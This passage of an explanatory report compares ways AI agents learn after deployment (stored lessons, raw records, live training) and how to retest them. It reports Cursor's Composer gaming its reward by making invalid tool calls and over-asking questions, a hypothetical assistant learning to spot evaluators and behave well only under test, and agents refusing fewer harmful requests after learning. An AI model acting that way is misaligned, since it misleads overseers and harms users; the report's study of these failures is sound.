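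There is better evidence that old lessons distort new ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a stream of grid puzzles and made it update its lessons after each. They then changed what the model could do and see while writing:

| How the model kept its experience | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons as it went | 43.2 |
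| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6 |

Hiding the old lessons raised the score by 20 points, so reading them must have made the new lessons worse. This influence is direct, because the model reads the old lessons while writing new ones. Old lessons could also influence new ones indirectly, by shaping the trajectories that the new ones are drawn from. Neither paper isolates this indirect influence, which would remain even after the manager deleted the old lessons.

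### The limits of deleting a bad lesson

Research on deleting private information suggests how hard the clean-up would be. In Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues' *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), an agent receives a secret code and saves a summary of its records that includes the code. The benchmark then deletes the original message. When asked once for the code, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave it in about two thirds of cases, while agents that had not received it never did. Even when only fragments of a code survived in separate records, along with the rule for joining them, three models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases.

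Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted message reduced recovery to zero. But the benchmark had a complete list of those summaries, which a real operator may not have. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a system that condenses its records into lossy summaries has already destroyed the trail needed to carry out a deletion.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) proposes that when a user deletes a message to a chatbot, the system should also delete every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, then every reply it wrote with those replies in its context, and so on. In one example, a user who has mentioned living in Paris deletes the messages that name the city, but a reader can still work out the location from later replies.

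This rule would be drastic for the shop. If the agent loads the bad refund rule in every session, every ticket since the refund rule appeared counts as affected, including those about late parcels. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the same problem, in which strict erasure also removes memories that merely "saw" the forgotten source. To erase more selectively, the operator needs to know which rules the agent had loaded during each ticket and which ticket each rule came from. Tools can also retain text that the operator tries to erase. In the open-source memory layer mem0, the delete operation copies the deleted text into a history database.

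A secret is at least easy to search for. A wrong lesson may survive only as a refund that looks like any other refund.

### Guidance for one task at a time

If bad rules are hard to remove, one response is never to store them. Wang and colleagues call their design Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps its trajectories and their outcomes. It may still draw rules from them, but it uses each set for only one task, and the system then discards it.

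For each task, the agent uses its records in one of four modes. In *none*, it reads them as they are. In *imitation*, it extracts patterns of action from past successes, and in *strategic*, it turns them into a broader plan. In *corrective*, it studies failures and writes warnings, with one success for contrast if the store has one.

The system chooses the mode from a log of how each has worked on similar tasks. It picks the mode $\mu$ with the highest score:

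$$\hat r(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{\max(n_\mu, 1)}}$$

The first term is the mode's average reward on past tasks, with similar and recent tasks counting for more. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, minus a small penalty if the mode needed an extra call to the model. The second term is an exploration bonus, where $N$ is the number of similar tasks in the comparison, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used this mode, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. A mode with few trials gets a larger bonus, so one unlucky result doesn't rule it out.

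In a worked example by Wang and colleagues, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The log contains ten similar tasks, and $c$ is 0.5:

| Mode | Times used | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | 4 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Strategic | 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Corrective | 2 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.19 |

The corrective mode wins. The agent retrieves three failures, in which it tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, put a potato on the table before heating it, and searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. It turns these into three warnings and heats the egg. The system saves the trajectory and the outcome but discards the warnings.

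### Does discarding the rules help?

Wang and colleagues tested the design on ALFWorld, on a simulated online shop and on a text game about school science experiments, with three models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then tried a separate set of tasks with its memory frozen.

Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, averaged over the nine combinations. Agents that kept only trajectories averaged 53.5%, those that kept only rules 49.0%, and those that kept both 49.3%. So adding stored rules to the records made agents worse on average. Storing rules was still better than having no memory in all nine combinations, and agents without memory averaged 40.6%.

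The agents that scored 59.9% and 53.5% both kept their records and stored no rules, but only Anti-Persistence could draw temporary rules from those records. Working out rules seems to be useful, and the trouble seems to come from storing them.

The most direct test compared two versions of the same system, one that saved its guidance for later tasks and one that discarded it. With Llama-4-Scout, discarding the guidance raised the success rate by 28.0 points on ALFWorld (from 26.7% to 54.7%) and by 12.3 points in the online shop (from 34.0% to 46.3%). With Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is better at these tasks, the gains were 3.3 and 6.7 points.

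Those figures suggest that stored rules may reduce performance less in stronger models. Wang and colleagues didn't run this comparison on Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest of the three, but their main results are consistent with that pattern. With Gemma, Anti-Persistence averaged 68.2%, only slightly above the 67.6% for the agent that kept both records and rules. All three are mid-sized models, well behind the leading commercial ones.

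Work by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it update its lessons after each one, with the correct solutions supplied. After ten passes, it solved only ten of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in a single update, it still solved every one. This suggests that the problem comes more from repeatedly rewriting lessons than from storing them, and an operator could avoid repeated rewriting without giving up rules.

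Two smaller tests by Wang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with each other. In the first, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in simulated everyday apps and solved 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no rules, that is five more tasks solved with correct rules and about one fewer with wrong ones. On those numbers, an operator should accept quite a few bad rules to get the good ones, unless the bad ones multiply, which this test didn't cover.

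In the second test, GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule before an agent stored it. This raised the rule-keeping agent's success in the online shop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence cut its success there from 56.0% to 44.0%. Neither test includes a measure of variation between runs, so both results may be partly luck.

Anti-Persistence also lets errors persist in one way, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the temporary guidance is wrong, the trajectory it shaped stays in the store and can lead the agent to the same wrong guidance next time. Two of the four modes learn only from tasks marked as successes, so they would learn from the speaker refund, which would also raise the score of whichever mode had produced it. The benchmarks supplied true outcomes, so the experiments don't show how the design performs when customers are pleased with refunds they weren't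 owed.

### What an agent loses without stored rules

Records are most useful when the new job resembles an old one, and Anti-Persistence retrieves only records of the same type of task. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested coding agents that drew on memories from other kinds of programming work. The agents averaged 0.560 with general written insights, 0.534 with raw trajectories and 0.523 with no memory. In one failed run, the agent hit an error because it followed commands from an old record that didn't suit the new task.

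The difference is small, and trajectories did as well or better on three of the six benchmarks. Still, lessons plausibly carry over better to new situations. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes an agent that moves objects and has to work in a layout it hasn't seen. The positions in its records are mostly useless there, but it can still follow a stored lesson to lift a cup slightly before carrying it.

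Stored lessons also make a repair more likely to last. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent that had fixed a mistake and saved the lesson succeeded 76.9% of the time the next time it saw the task, against 52.4% for an agent that only retried. Since the comparison was with retrying, a saved record of the successful attempt might have done just as well.

The shop's manager would also find it harder to check what guides the agent. A manager can read forty rules in an afternoon but not several thousand tickets, and under Anti-Persistence the guidance the agent used is gone after each task. The operator could copy that guidance into a log that people can read and the agent can't. This would preserve the design's main protection, but the log would have a new entry for every task and would help only after the agent had acted.

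Zhang and colleagues favour keeping raw records for now, but concede that long-running agents will eventually have to compress them. Xiong and colleagues shrank the hospital agent's store from 1,012 cases to 248, partly by dropping cases it rarely retrieved, while its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.9%. Dropping such cases could do harm elsewhere, since researchers at IBM have found that much of a memory's value comes from rare lessons.

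### Keeping the rule and the record together

An operator may be able to keep both the records and the rules. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiTrace, which stores short lessons and links each one to the full record of the task it came from. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the original record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed task.

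Lee and colleagues first looked at why memory makes agents fail. They collected 355 failures across five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In one case, the agent followed a rule that a task was complete once an object sat next to a lit lamp, although the run the rule was drawn from contradicted it. An agent that could open that run might have noticed the contradiction.

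WikiTrace averaged 90.2% across eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0% for the same lessons without the links and 79.5% for no memory. It cost 1.17 times as much per task as the lessons alone. The agent opened records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones, so to some extent it was choosing when to check.

The 87.0% result counts against the view that stored rules are the problem, because the rules helped a great deal without any records attached. They probably worked because Lee and colleagues wrote each rule from a single run, never merged or rewrote it, and used only runs in which the agent had no memory. No earlier rule could have shaped those runs, so error reproduction could not start.

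A deployed agent that keeps learning would soon be writing lessons from tasks that its older lessons had influenced, and WikiTrace hasn't been tested under that condition. Its stores were also small, with lessons from at most 54 runs, few enough for the agent to read them all at the start of every task. And it wasn't compared with an agent that kept only the records, so the records could account for most of the benefit.

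Another way to keep rules is to test each one before saving it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that freely written lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm just outside their proper scope, and that broad lessons did the most harm. Its system tries each new lesson on the kind of task it came from, on cases near the edge of its scope and on older tasks, and saves it only if the results support it. One trial with an opened box would have been enough to test the kettle rule.

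## The case for training the model on live use

People who want to train the model itself accept that notes help when a task comes back, but they think handling new tasks well depends on the weights. An agent can remember exactly how it handled a headphone refund and still mishandle a complaint that nobody has made before. In their view, skills such as knowing when to ask a question or how to recover from a failed tool call come from training, so a model that never trains on its own work will improve very little at the parts of the job it hasn't seen.

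The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that good retrieval and a large enough context window might give a model everything it needs in practice without changing its weights, just as engineers built aeroplanes without copying the flapping of wings.

### How Cursor trains on its users

Cursor, which makes a programming editor, has published accounts of training two models on its customers' behaviour. The simpler one, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor quickly learns which suggestions people want.

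Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turn this into training. They use reinforcement learning (RL), which gives each action a number called a reward and adjusts the weights so that high-reward actions become more likely. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

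$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

To work out how to change the weights $\theta$, Cursor uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

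Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what the model $\pi_\theta$ does, and $R$ is the reward. Each example makes the model more likely to repeat an action that earned a positive reward and less likely to repeat one that earned a negative reward. The average has to be over actions of the *current* model, so after every update the old data is slightly out of date. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users to collect data for the next one. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

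The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. This is an improvement, since a wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, but it isn't evidence that Tab got better at writing code.

Composer is closer to the other agents discussed here, because it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such models in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that live training removes the need to simulate either.

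Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, uses them to update all the model's weights, and then tests the new version. The tests include CursorBench, which Cursor built from real requests by its own engineers and researchers, along with hand-picked solutions. If the tests show no significant drop in performance, Cursor releases the new version to users. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

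Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Still, programmers seldom ask for exactly the same edit twice, so the gains suggest some of what Composer learned carried over to new work.

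### Scoring well without helping

Composer also found ways to raise its reward without helping users, a problem known as *reward hacking*. At first, Cursor left an example out of the training data if the agent had made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data and counting them as failures. Cursor doesn't explain in its account how it discovered the problem.

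The other case was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Staff noticed the drop while monitoring the editing rate and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

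The same arithmetic applies to Composer as to Tab. When a model's expected reward is negative, it will take any available option worth zero. Cursor intended Tab to have such an option, which was to show nothing, but it created two for Composer by accident, and Composer found them.

This also makes the A/B result harder to interpret. If an agent asks a question whenever an edit looks risky, it will make only the safe edits, and more of those will stay in the code. Cursor reported the number of suggestions for Tab, but not the number of edits Composer's 2.28% is based on.

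Jackson and colleagues think live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because a hack that passes a benchmark can still frustrate real users trying to finish their work. They treat each hack as a bug report. This argument is only partly convincing, because users can correct the model only through the reward, and in both cases the reward was at fault. Cursor discovered the excessive questions from the editing rate, which somebody there happened to be tracking separately. An operator who trains on live use needs several such measures and people to watch them.

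### Notes and weights on the same puzzles

Cursor's results don't show whether notes would have worked as well. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) makes that comparison using puzzles from ARC, a test where the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

The learner sees 25 kinds of puzzle eight times each, in bursts with gaps between them. The grid is new each time, so the learner can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. On each puzzle, it can view a worked example or submit an answer. It loses one point for each example and each wrong answer, and the full budget of 16 if it fails the puzzle. After 200 puzzles, it stops learning and takes two tests, one with new grids for the 25 familiar rules and the other with 100 puzzles whose rules it hasn't seen.

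Each learner competes against a copy of itself that starts every puzzle with nothing learned. If the copy uses an average share $U_0$ of the budget and the learner uses $U$, the learner has saved

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

The main learner was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, or weights. It ran inside prime-agent, an agent framework that supplies tools and a memory store. Lenton and colleagues let it play, asked a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, what it would have done at each point, and trained the small model to give the stronger model's replies. In other runs, the stronger model wrote notes for the small one instead.

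| What the small model carried forward | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The stronger model's notes, with expert guidance for both | 34% | −5% |
| Every file the stronger model had saved, in every prompt | 64% | 2% |
| Trained weights, one user | 57% | 29% |
| Trained weights, two users | 55% | 40% |
| Trained weights, four users | 51% | 39% |

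With every saved file in its context, the small model did about as well on familiar rules as the trained version. On new rules, the files didn't measurably help, but training clearly did. This is good evidence that skill at new tasks has to come from the weights, at least for a small model.

In the runs with several users, each user brought their own 25 kinds of puzzle, and one learner trained on all of them. With one user, training raised the share of new puzzles solved from 19% to 49%. With two users, the share rose from about 18% to 62% (Lorica, 2026, *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*).

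Part of that gain came from learning to use the framework. The untrained model solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles inside prime-agent, but 31 without it. About two thirds of its attempts in the framework ended because it repeatedly failed to write an action the program could read. So with one user, roughly 12 of the 30 points may only have recovered what the model had lost by working in the framework. The other 18 are harder to discount, because when Lenton and colleagues gave the untrained model the page of playing rules that the stronger model had read, it solved 22 to 33 puzzles per test, compared with 47 to 52 after training.

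The notes may have failed on new rules because they were the wrong kind. The puzzle rules share a set of simple operations, such as shifting an object or filling cells, and notes about those might carry over. Lenton and colleagues told GLM-5.3 Flash to build a library of small reusable functions, but it mostly stored whole solutions, and only one function served two puzzles. They then gave it the real library used to build the familiar rules. This still brought no savings on new rules, because the model hardly used the functions.

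Notes can still carry over a little. GLM-5.3 Flash's ordinary notes saved about 8% on new rules once the researchers had run enough tests to measure it, and Kim and colleagues also found a small benefit from general insights in programming. Both effects are much smaller than that of training here.

The notes did poorly on *familiar* rules partly because of a retrieval problem. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for all 25 kinds of puzzle, but prime-agent showed it at most six entries at the start of a puzzle and chose them without information about which puzzle was coming. The store had an entry for the puzzle on 154 occasions, and the model was shown that entry on 40 of them. On those 40, the model solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of the budget, compared with 23.7% on the rest. With expert guidance to keep a tested program for each puzzle and look for it first, the model saved 74% on familiar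 rules. Better retrieval can fix much of this problem without training.

The comparison also gave training two advantages. The small model had 21,047 of the stronger model's replies to learn from, or about 21 million tokens, while all the saved files came to about 89,000 tokens. It was also imitating a better player rather than learning from results. Lenton and colleagues tried training on results alone, but the small model won too few puzzles at first and stopped improving. Cursor learns from users' reactions, but it uses billions of tokens per cycle. Neither case shows that an operator could train a model on the outcomes of a few hundred finished jobs.

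### Forgetting, including safety training

Catastrophic forgetting, the damage that new training can do to old abilities, happens because a model uses the same weights for many tasks. A training step with step size $\eta$ moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error on new data, $L_{\text{new}}$. The effect on the error for an old task is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

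If the two tasks require opposite changes to the weights, the product of the gradients is negative and the error on the old task goes up. The new data doesn't correct this because it contains no examples of the old task.

The usual remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. Lenton and colleagues trained on every game so far in each round and found no measurable forgetting. With four users, the small model saved 55% on the half of the puzzles it had practised most recently and 47% on the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. But they checked only puzzles used in training, and a model can retain those while forgetting things that were not replayed.

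Safety training is the most worrying thing that live training could weaken. A model's habit of refusing harmful requests also comes from training, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that nothing separates the weights behind it from the rest. In its example, a coding assistant refuses a request about a security flaw, and the user replies that they test systems for a living, which is usually true. If the assistant trains on user satisfaction, it learns over thousands of such exchanges to give way when users push back, even though no one has attacked it.

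This is an argument rather than an experiment, but Cursor relies on the same mechanism, in which users' reactions change the weights. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought live learning at scale was still quite far off for the leading models. Two months later, Cursor said it was releasing a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. The only pre-release test it named was CursorBench, which measures usefulness to programmers.

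### Google's "sleep" phase

Google researchers have tried to design a model that doesn't forget. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model alternate between working and sleeping. While awake, the model takes in information and holds it in short-term memory. During sleep, it stops accepting input and moves what it has learned into its long-term weights.

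IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026) describes two stages of sleep. In the first, the model gains extra parameters, including new memory blocks, and trains them to reproduce what it could do with the information in its context. Storing new knowledge in added parameters helps avoid overwriting old knowledge. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice problems, filters them and trains on them with reinforcement learning. Anthropic also uses the term "dreaming", but for a process that edits a store of notes and does not change the weights.

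When the model learned several unfamiliar languages in succession, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell, according to IT之家. It also did better than other methods on mathematics problems. These results are encouraging for the problem of forgetting, but a model that retains everything will also retain wrong lessons. The tests also used benchmark tasks rather than live work, where customers may be mistaken or easily pleased.

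### Inspection, reversal, privacy and cost

The shop's manager can read the lessons saved in outside memory, but has to test the agent on sample returns to find out what is in the weights. Lorica thinks weight updates may build more general skills, but still considers outside memory easier to inspect, correct and roll back.

Weight updates are partly reversible. Lenton and colleagues trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of the original model, and kept a copy from every round. An operator who does this can return to any earlier version. But going back also discards every good lesson learned since that version, whereas deleting a note removes only that note. The operator also has to remove the bad examples from the training records. Replay protects old skills by training on old records again, so if the mistaken speaker refund is still among them, the next round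 will teach it again.

Privacy depends on who shares the model. An operator can give each customer a separate memory store, but a single set of weights that trains on everyone's work could reveal one customer's information to another. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't measure it. A separate adapter for each customer would avoid it. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin go further and imagine everyone having their own model that is always training. As the founders of Engram, they have a commercial interest in that idea. Separation also loses the benefit of learning from other users' work. In the puzzle experiment, the learner that trained on two users' work saved 40% on new rules, against 29% with one user.

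Training is also expensive. For one user and 200 puzzles, it took 263 hours of H100 time, at an estimated $1,182, plus $71 for the stronger model's replies. Only 25 of the 177 training rounds changed the adapter. Putting every saved file into the prompt instead adds about 89,000 tokens to each call, which costs less than a fifth of a cent at the price Lenton and colleagues list for the small model. The training bill would cover roughly 700,000 such calls, not counting the cost of writing the files. For recurring tasks, where the two methods did about equally well, saved files are much better value.

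An operator also needs a model it can train, which may rule out a rented one. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, whose weights can be downloaded.

The store-credit rule belongs in a note, because the shop may change the rule next month and the manager will want the agent to follow the new one the same day. Dealing with an angry message about three different orders is a better candidate for training, but one shop is unlikely to have enough feedback. A company that supplies agents to thousands of shops might have enough, but then one shop's wrong refunds could affect how the agent behaves at all the others.

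## The case for testing an agent again after it has learned

A test result applies to the agent as it was when tested. Suppose the online shop tries its agent on 200 sample tickets in March, likes the results and puts it to work. By June, the agent has saved 90 lessons. The model hasn't changed, but the agent now reads lessons it didn't have in March, and the March results can't show how it uses them. People who hold this position accept an agent that learns from notes, records or training, as long as its operator tests it again afterwards.

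Software companies already retest a program when they change it or its settings. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, a guide for developers, describes an agent's memory as both data and a "behavior-influencing configuration layer". On that view, the shop's agent has changed its own settings 90 times since anyone last tested it.

### How an evaluation expires

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued for retesting models whose weights change in use. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then release it, so evaluators test the same model that people use. If the model keeps learning after release, the evaluators' report gradually goes out of date, even though nobody has announced a new version.

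The post follows an imaginary coding assistant for six months. The assistant might gain a dangerous ability, such as exploiting software flaws, from security researchers who discuss those flaws with it for good reasons. It might refuse less often, for example when users say they test systems for a living. Or it might learn that formal, systematic questions tend to come from evaluators, and be more careful only when it sees such questions.

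A second test would reveal a new ability or a weaker tendency to refuse, but not that the assistant had learned to recognise tests, because it would behave well again. Evaluators can partly address this by using ordinary past requests as test cases.

These are thought experiments, but *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports a similar loss of caution in models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. Over 200 training steps, small Qwen models gradually became less safe on a benchmark of harmful requests. An agent that operates a computer avoided phishing sites before such training but no longer did afterwards. No users pressed these models to comply, so refusals can weaken without the pressure in the Oxford example.

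The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four responses, and says that none of them is fully developed:

- *Drift bounds* would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with a new test if it strays too far.
- *Update logs* would record what the model learned in use, so that investigators could later work out how its behaviour changed.
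- *Compartmentalisation* would separate the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn.
- *Continuous certification* would replace a single approval with monitoring of the live system by regulators.

A model that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests, so continuous testing could make it better at passing them without making it any safer. An operator can prevent this by testing a copy with learning switched off and keeping the test logs out of the training data. The copy will be slightly older than the live model, but that seems a minor drawback.

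The post also suggests examining the model's internals. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check after each update that those features were still there. This might give earlier warning than behavioural tests, but existing methods describe a model that isn't changing, and nobody has mature tools for tracking features through training.

### Why fixed weights don't keep a test valid

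The Oxford post excludes memory from its argument because an operator who finds a harmful document in a memory store can delete it, while nobody knows how to remove a bad pattern from a model's weights as reliably.

This is a good argument about repair, although a deleted rule can come back through the tickets it influenced. But it is irrelevant to whether an old test result still holds. Two experiments show that an agent with fixed weights can become much less safe as its store changes.

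*Your Agent May Misevolve* describes an experiment in which a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, also checked whether the content of the memory was responsible. Their agents did harmless tasks on simulated websites and saved what they learned. The agents then received harmful requests, along with the three most relevant items from memory. Because memory also lengthens the input, which can itself change a model's behaviour, the researchers ran a version that replaced the memory with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage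 of harmful requests that each agent carried out.

| Model | Before learning | After learning | No memory, longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the change. In a related experiment that kept the agents' memory stores fixed during the tests, the percentage rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. Some of those 21 increases are small enough to be due to chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce an increase in every case. These models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may be less affected.

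According to Zhao and colleagues, the saved items mostly show how to complete tasks and rarely when to stop. Each is harmless by itself, but GPT-4o behaved less safely as it retrieved more of them. In a simulated household, between 18% and 39% of the cases that turned unsafe did so mainly because the memory fixed formatting errors that had kept the agent from finishing, rather than because the agent became less cautious. When the saved items also included refusals, the agents did less harm but began to turn down ordinary requests, so a new test needs both harmful and ordinary requests.

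These results also make some of the Oxford proposals look weaker. An agent with fixed weights and a separate store is already compartmentalised, with its safety training in the part that never changes, yet it still refused less often. Inspecting the weights would reveal no problem. Drift bounds would also be hard to set, because the amount of new text is a poor guide to how much the agent's behaviour changes. For example, one added line about refunds could change it more than a hundred lines about parcel sizes.

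### Reproducing one decision

If a customer complains about how an agent handled a refund, the manager may want to know why the agent handled it that way. The cause could be the model's original training, something the agent learned later, or a combination of the two. To find out, the manager has to restore the agent to the state it was in when it received the request and run the request again.

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), a survey, writes an agent's output as

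$$y_t \sim f_\theta\big(\phi(o_t, s_t) \oplus \psi(M_t; q_t)\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, and $s_t$ is any other state it has. The function $\psi$ uses a query $q_t$ to retrieve entries from the store $M_t$, and $\oplus$ joins them to the rest of the input. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model $f_\theta$ draws its output at random from a range of possible outputs. A snapshot therefore has to cover six things:

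| What to save | Why the answer could change without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier may have replaced the model |
| Instructions | Somebody may have edited them |
| Tools and their results | The order database has changed since the complaint |
| Contents of the store | The agent has added, edited or deleted lessons |
| Retrieved entries | The same store can yield different entries |
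| Random settings | The model may choose differently on each run |

The entries an agent retrieves need their own record because search results can change even when the stored text stays the same. In the system built by Tablan and colleagues, for example, a lesson's rank depends partly on ratings from earlier tasks. On Anthropic's managed service, the agent reads its memories as ordinary files, and the session's event log records each read. Microsoft has defined separate log entries for creating, searching, updating and deleting memories.

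The most important random setting is the *temperature*, $T$. A model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$ and picks token $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 1, a model at a temperature of 0.7 picks the lower-scoring token 19% of the time. At 0.1, it does so about once in 22,000 times. Zhao and colleagues tested two memory systems, one at each of these temperatures. Even a very low temperature doesn't guarantee identical answers from a model hosted by a supplier, because small differences in how the supplier's computers do the arithmetic can change which token is picked when the scores are close. Reproducing a decision therefore usually means running the request many times and counting how often the agent makes the same choice.

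### One request, two answers

Suppose a customer of the shop writes, "The tracking page says you delivered my parcel yesterday, but I don't have it." On Monday, the agent asks the courier to investigate and tells the customer to expect an answer within three days.

On Wednesday, the agent correctly replaces a parcel that the courier has confirmed as lost. It saves the lesson "when a parcel is missing, send a replacement the same day", which leaves out the courier's confirmation. On Thursday, another customer sends the same message as on Monday, and the agent posts a second parcel at once. The model, instructions and tools are the same as on Monday.

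To find the cause, the manager loads each snapshot, replaces the real tools with copies that can't post anything, and runs the message 20 times. The manager then deletes the new lesson from Thursday's store and runs it 20 times more. With invented but plausible numbers, the results might be:

| Store | Runs in which the agent sent a replacement |
|---|---|
| Monday's | 1 of 20 |
| Thursday's | 17 of 20 |
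| Thursday's, without the new lesson | 2 of 20 |

If the manager had run each day's store only once, the two answers would have matched nearly one time in five, and the change would have gone unnoticed. The last row also matters, because the agent saved other lessons that week, any of which might have caused the change. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that change themselves, argues that the before-and-after comparison in *Your Agent May Misevolve* shows that safety fell overall, but doesn't establish that learning, rather than chance, caused a particular failure.

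Replays are also limited because the copied tools can return only what the real tools returned in the original run. If the agent looks up a different order this time, the recording contains no result for it, and somebody has to build a realistic substitute.

### Version history and review

The easiest check is a full history of the store, like the one Anthropic's service keeps. Nobody can edit the saved copies, but the service may delete older ones after 30 days. It always keeps the recent versions of each entry, so entries that the agent edits often are the most likely to have gaps in their history. A shop that gets complaints two months after a sale would have to export the history regularly to be sure of having the versions from the time of the sale. The history shows what changed and when, but not whether the change helped.

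Reviewing lessons before they take effect can stop a bad one from reaching a customer. In Microsoft's design, an agent can only propose something to remember. Separate software checks the proposal's source, sensitivity and scope, then saves, rejects or quarantines it. A person could do the same job for the shop. At three minutes per lesson, reviewing the 90 lessons from March to June would take four and a half hours, which is manageable for one agent but not for hundreds.

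A careful reviewer would probably have asked about the courier's confirmation. But review can't catch an entry that is fine when the reviewer sees it and causes trouble later. In an example from Microsoft, a manager mentions that a project is due on December 15, and an assistant saves the remark. The date in the official schedule then changes to November 18, but the assistant keeps answering "December 15". Its designers should have had it look up the date each time. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) describes a broader problem, in which entries stay correct but agents misuse them as the requests or the rest of the store change. A reviewer who read the stores in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues would also have found only harmless advice.

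### Trials on fixed cases

The operator has to run the agent to find such problems. Wang and colleagues did this after every update to an agent's memory, not only at the end. During each test, they froze the agent's memory, its ratings and its record of past outcomes. They also kept the test logs out of later updates, so the agent could not learn the test.

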